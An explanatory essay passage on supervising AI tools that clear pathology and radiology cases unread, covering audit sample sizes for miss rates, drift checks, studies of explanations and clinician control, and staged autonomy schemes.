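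Returning cleared cases to the list works best as a check if pathologists can't tell which cases the software cleared, because of automation bias. If the software marks suspicious areas on flagged biopsies, pathologists can recognize a cleared biopsy by its lack of marks, so the department would have to hide the marks until the pathologist had recorded her own diagnosis.

### What a random audit can find

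When a radiologist reads every image, a hospital can look for cases where she disagrees with the AI or a colleague. When the AI clears an image without a radiologist reading it, there is no second opinion to compare. Nash and colleagues therefore propose that radiologists read a random sample of the images the AI has called normal. They doubt that hospitals could rely on reports of harm instead, because staff report few of the problems that occur with medical devices.

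In the hypothetical laboratory, auditing 5% of cleared cases would take pathologists around two hours, since they would read about 25 of the 493 cleared biopsies. But on average they would find only one in every twenty missed cancers. With 3 missed cancers among the 493, the audit would have an 86% chance of finding none of them. For each missed cancer the audit found, the laboratory would process about 6,700 biopsies and 19 other missed cancers would go unnoticed.

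The purpose of an audit is to estimate the miss rate, and this too takes a lot of reading. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of reading *n* cleared cases without finding a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 cases:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A department that reads 3,000 randomly chosen cleared cases without finding a miss can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of cleared cases are misses. If it finds one miss, it needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim, and if it finds two, it needs about 6,300. These figures assume that the auditor never overlooks a cancer. If she finds only 90% of cancers, the department needs about 3,300 cases instead of 3,000.

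At five minutes each, 3,000 cases take 250 hours. A laboratory that clears 5,000 biopsies a year and audits 5% of them would need 12 years. Even a good tool could fail the test. The chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a miss depends on the tool's true miss rate:

| True miss rate among cleared cases | Chance of no misses in 3,000 audited cases |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.014% (the laboratory with 10 cancers per 1,000) | 65% |

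The laboratory with 300 cancers per 1,000 has a miss rate of 0.6%, so it could not truthfully claim a rate below 0.1%. It would have to decide whether 0.6% was acceptable, perhaps by comparing it with its own pathologists' miss rate.

Audits are also slow to reveal that a tool is getting worse. Nash and colleagues explain that performance can drift as patients, equipment or diagnostic criteria change. If the first laboratory audited 250 cleared biopsies a year, it would expect to find 1 or 2 missed cancers. If the tool's miss rate tripled, the laboratory would expect to find 4 or 5, which might be enough to raise concern after a year. The laboratory with fewer cancers would expect to find one miss in 28 years, or one in 9 years if the rate tripled, so its audit would be almost useless for detecting a decline.

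Twelve laboratories could reach 3,000 audited cases in a year by pooling their results. That would be good evidence about the tool overall, but one laboratory with a faulty scanner could miss many cancers without much effect on the pooled figure. Pathologists wanted local testing to find such problems.

Other checks would give a faster warning. A laboratory could track the share of biopsies the tool clears, since a jump from 49% to 60% would be visible within a few hundred cases. It could also run the same few hundred known cancers through the tool every month, rescanning the slides each time to detect scanner faults. If sensitivity had dropped from 99% to 90%, the tool would miss about 30 of 300 known cancers instead of 3. Pathologists could also read the cleared biopsies that came closest to being flagged, since misses are probably more common among them. This would find more cancers per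 hour than random sampling, but the laboratory couldn't use the results to estimate the overall miss rate.

These checks could give a pathologist good reason to believe that the tool works well overall. But they wouldn't reassure someone who objects that a particular patient's cancer will be missed. An audit lets clinicians count errors, but most of the patients affected would still be diagnosed late.

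### Proof or explanation?

Many writers on AI in pathology expected clinicians to want reasons as well as results. "Explainable AI" partly shows how it reached an answer, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced it. One theory in the literature King and colleagues reviewed was that pathologists would need explainable AI before they could trust a tool enough to work on the loop. Similarly, in one model of how clinicians accept decision support, users must see the rules behind an output to decide whether to follow it.

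In that review, King and colleagues had already argued that explanations can describe how a system works in general but rarely reveal much about an individual decision. They also noted that researchers had questioned the reliability of highlighted images in radiology. They recommended rigorous evaluation instead, as with medicines that doctors prescribe without fully understanding how they work.

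Most of the pathologists they later interviewed agreed. They didn't mind that AI was a "black box" if a proper evaluation had shown it to be accurate and useful. Several said that pathologists are black boxes too, since an experienced pathologist may recognise a disease at a glance and struggle to explain how. Surgeons and other doctors accept pathology reports without looking at the slides. Some interviewees also feared that insisting on explanations would limit what AI could do. The interviewers asked about black boxes but not directly about explainable AI, so some of these pathologists might still have welcomed explanations.

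In a survey cited by King and colleagues, radiologists emphasised evaluation, including on their own data, but also required algorithms to be understandable. King and colleagues suggest that pathologists may be less demanding because their own reasoning is harder to put into words. In *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study about diagnosing rare diseases, one participant would trust AI after a good randomised trial, as with a new heart drug, but many others thought trust had to rest on knowing how the algorithm works.

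Clinicians may want explanations and still not benefit from them. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten images without AI, then ten at each of four levels of AI explanation. The AI was correct about 81% of the time.

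| What the AI showed | Trust, compared with the diagnosis alone (5-point scale) | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | – | about 74% |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | −0.05 | about 74% |
| As above, plus the tumour's location | +0.06 | about 66% |
| As above, plus high- and low-confidence areas | −0.15 | about 67% |

None of the differences in trust was statistically significant, but both drops in accuracy were. Clinicians also took longer with the fullest explanation and found it harder to understand. Everyone went through the levels in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the decline. At every level, clinicians reported more trust in the AI's suggestions than they had reported in AI beforehand. Using the tool may therefore have increased trust more than any explanation did, although the earlier question was about AI systems in general.

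The lung nodule experiment also varied the AI's type of output, but this had no significant effect on radiologists' assessments. In the mammography experiment with secretly altered ratings, an explanation could make a wrong answer more convincing. These results give little reason to expect that explanations would help clinicians spot errors, though they come from small experiments on tools that advise clinicians.

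A further problem with explaining cleared cases is that a pathologist who studies the AI's reasons for calling a biopsy normal is back to checking individual cases. The tool may also have little to show her, because it has no suspicious area to highlight. Explanations could still be useful during testing and audits. If pathologists learned from them that the tool had missed five cancers because it ignored tissue at the edge of the slide, they could stop it from clearing similar slides.

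Evaluation is therefore the better basis for supervising a tool. A clinician who trusts it because of its record can leave cases unread, which she couldn't do if her trust depended on its answers making sense to her.

### Is a little control enough?

Clinicians might accept much less control than they have now if they kept some. The best-known evidence comes from outside medicine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well American school pupils had done in a maths test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and chose whether to use their own forecasts or a statistical model's. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and varied how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

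| What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model: 288 people in a laboratory | Chose the model: 816 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Change each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Change each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

Letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised uptake almost as much as letting them adjust by up to 10, even though 2 percentiles is small compared with the average error of 17.5. Those with the 2-percentile limit didn't use all of it, moving the forecasts by 1.3 on average. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm again after learning how well they had done.

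Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts than those who couldn't, because more of them gave up their own forecasts, which were much worse than the model's. In Sele and Chugunova's similar experiment, adjustments made predictions slightly worse. The alternative to the model was supposed to be just as accurate, and most people chose the model even without control. Control improves accuracy when it persuades people to use a better tool that they would otherwise reject. For people who would have used the tool anyway, it mainly gives them a chance to make its answers worse.

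In all of these experiments, participants saw the details of every pupil. They accepted limits on overruling the model, but nobody asked them to leave cases unseen. The results therefore don't show that pathologists would let AI clear biopsies if they could make small changes to its work. For a clearing tool, the nearest equivalents to those changes would be letting pathologists set its threshold, exclude some kinds of tissue or call back a few cases. It is unknown whether any of these would have the same effect on pathologists, but an experiment could easily test this by offering the same tool with and without them.

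Experiments have mostly given clinicians more control over a tool that advises them. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019), twelve pathologists assessed prostate images using a search tool that found similar images from past cases. In one version, they could refine the search by selecting part of the image, picking good examples or moving a slider for a feature such as fused glands. The other version only listed the closest matches.

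The pathologists rated the adjustable version as more capable (6.0 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale) and were far more willing to use it in practice (5.6 against 2.7). All twelve preferred it. Their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between versions, although the study was too small to detect subtle changes. Control was probably not the only reason they trusted it more. Better results may also have contributed, since in separate tests refining a search produced images with more of the features pathologists wanted.

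Giving clinicians more room to think for themselves doesn't always help. In the second part of their sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 228 critical care physicians to choose treatments for difficult cases. The AI gave some physicians a single recommendation, others two or three options to consider, and others a list of options to avoid. The physicians always made the final choice.

| Advice | Best treatment chosen | Best treatment if physicians had always followed the advice |
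|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

Physicians did significantly better with one recommendation than with a list of treatments to avoid, although no type of advice made them significantly better than having none. When the single recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment. Some said the advice made them think harder about the patient, while several of those given options were frustrated by comparing conflicting suggestions. The results suggest that a clear proposal is easier to correct than a vague one, at least for a physician who can see the whole case, although Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the looser formats to protect physicians from bad advice. A hospital that lets AI clear cases also gives up this chance for physicians to improve on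 poor advice.

Clinician control also has drawbacks. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition that can lead to cancer), found that examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust it. Limited control could be better for patients than full control if it satisfies clinicians without letting them overrule many correct results. But it could also make clinicians feel responsible for a process they can barely influence. To have real influence over a clearing tool, they would need the power to change its threshold or stop it.

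### Autonomy in stages

One way to combine these remedies is to give a tool more freedom as evidence about it builds up. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels of autonomy. At the first, the AI only looks for problems and raises alerts. At the second, it makes recommendations, and people review all of its output. At the third, it can act directly on a few clearly defined tasks under continued supervision. A tool would move up only after proving reliable and safe at the level below.

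They write mainly about language models that help manage patients' care, but the idea fits clearing too. The British National Commission on regulating AI in healthcare also recommended staged authorisations in September 2026, which Healthcare Management compared in its headline to learner drivers' L-plates.

Pathology has already tried something like this. The FDA first let AutoPap recheck cervical smears, and only later let it clear some without a human reading them. This shows that a regulator can workably expand a tool's autonomy in stages. There seems to be no published record of whether cytotechnologists trusted the machine more at each stage. The hospitals in Articulate Pro also introduced their AI in stages, but they did not let it clear cases.

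A laboratory that wanted to go further could first run the tool silently while pathologists read every biopsy. If the tool would clear 5,000 biopsies a year, pathologists would read 3,000 of them in about seven months. If the miss rate was acceptable, the tool could begin to clear one kind of tissue, with pathologists auditing perhaps a fifth of the cleared biopsies and later a twentieth. The advantage of this order is that pathologists do most of the reading needed to measure the miss rate while they are still reading every biopsy anyway.

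Evidence from one stage may not hold for the next. If pathologists can see the AI's results while they read, they may miss the same cancers it does, which would make the tool look safer than it is. Running the AI silently, with its results hidden from them, avoids this. Results for one version of the software also may not apply to the next. A newer version of the software used in MASAI did better on past mammograms, but a department would have to test it to know this, and a threshold chosen for the old version might no longer be suitable.

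A staged scheme also needs a way to restore human checks. Vara, for example, promises a return to full human reading if its software's performance slips. If the hypothetical laboratory did the same, its pathologists would suddenly go from reading 507 of every 1,000 biopsies to reading all 1,000. A department that had left posts unfilled after adopting the tool might not have enough pathologists to do this, even if everyone agreed that the tool should stop clearing cases.
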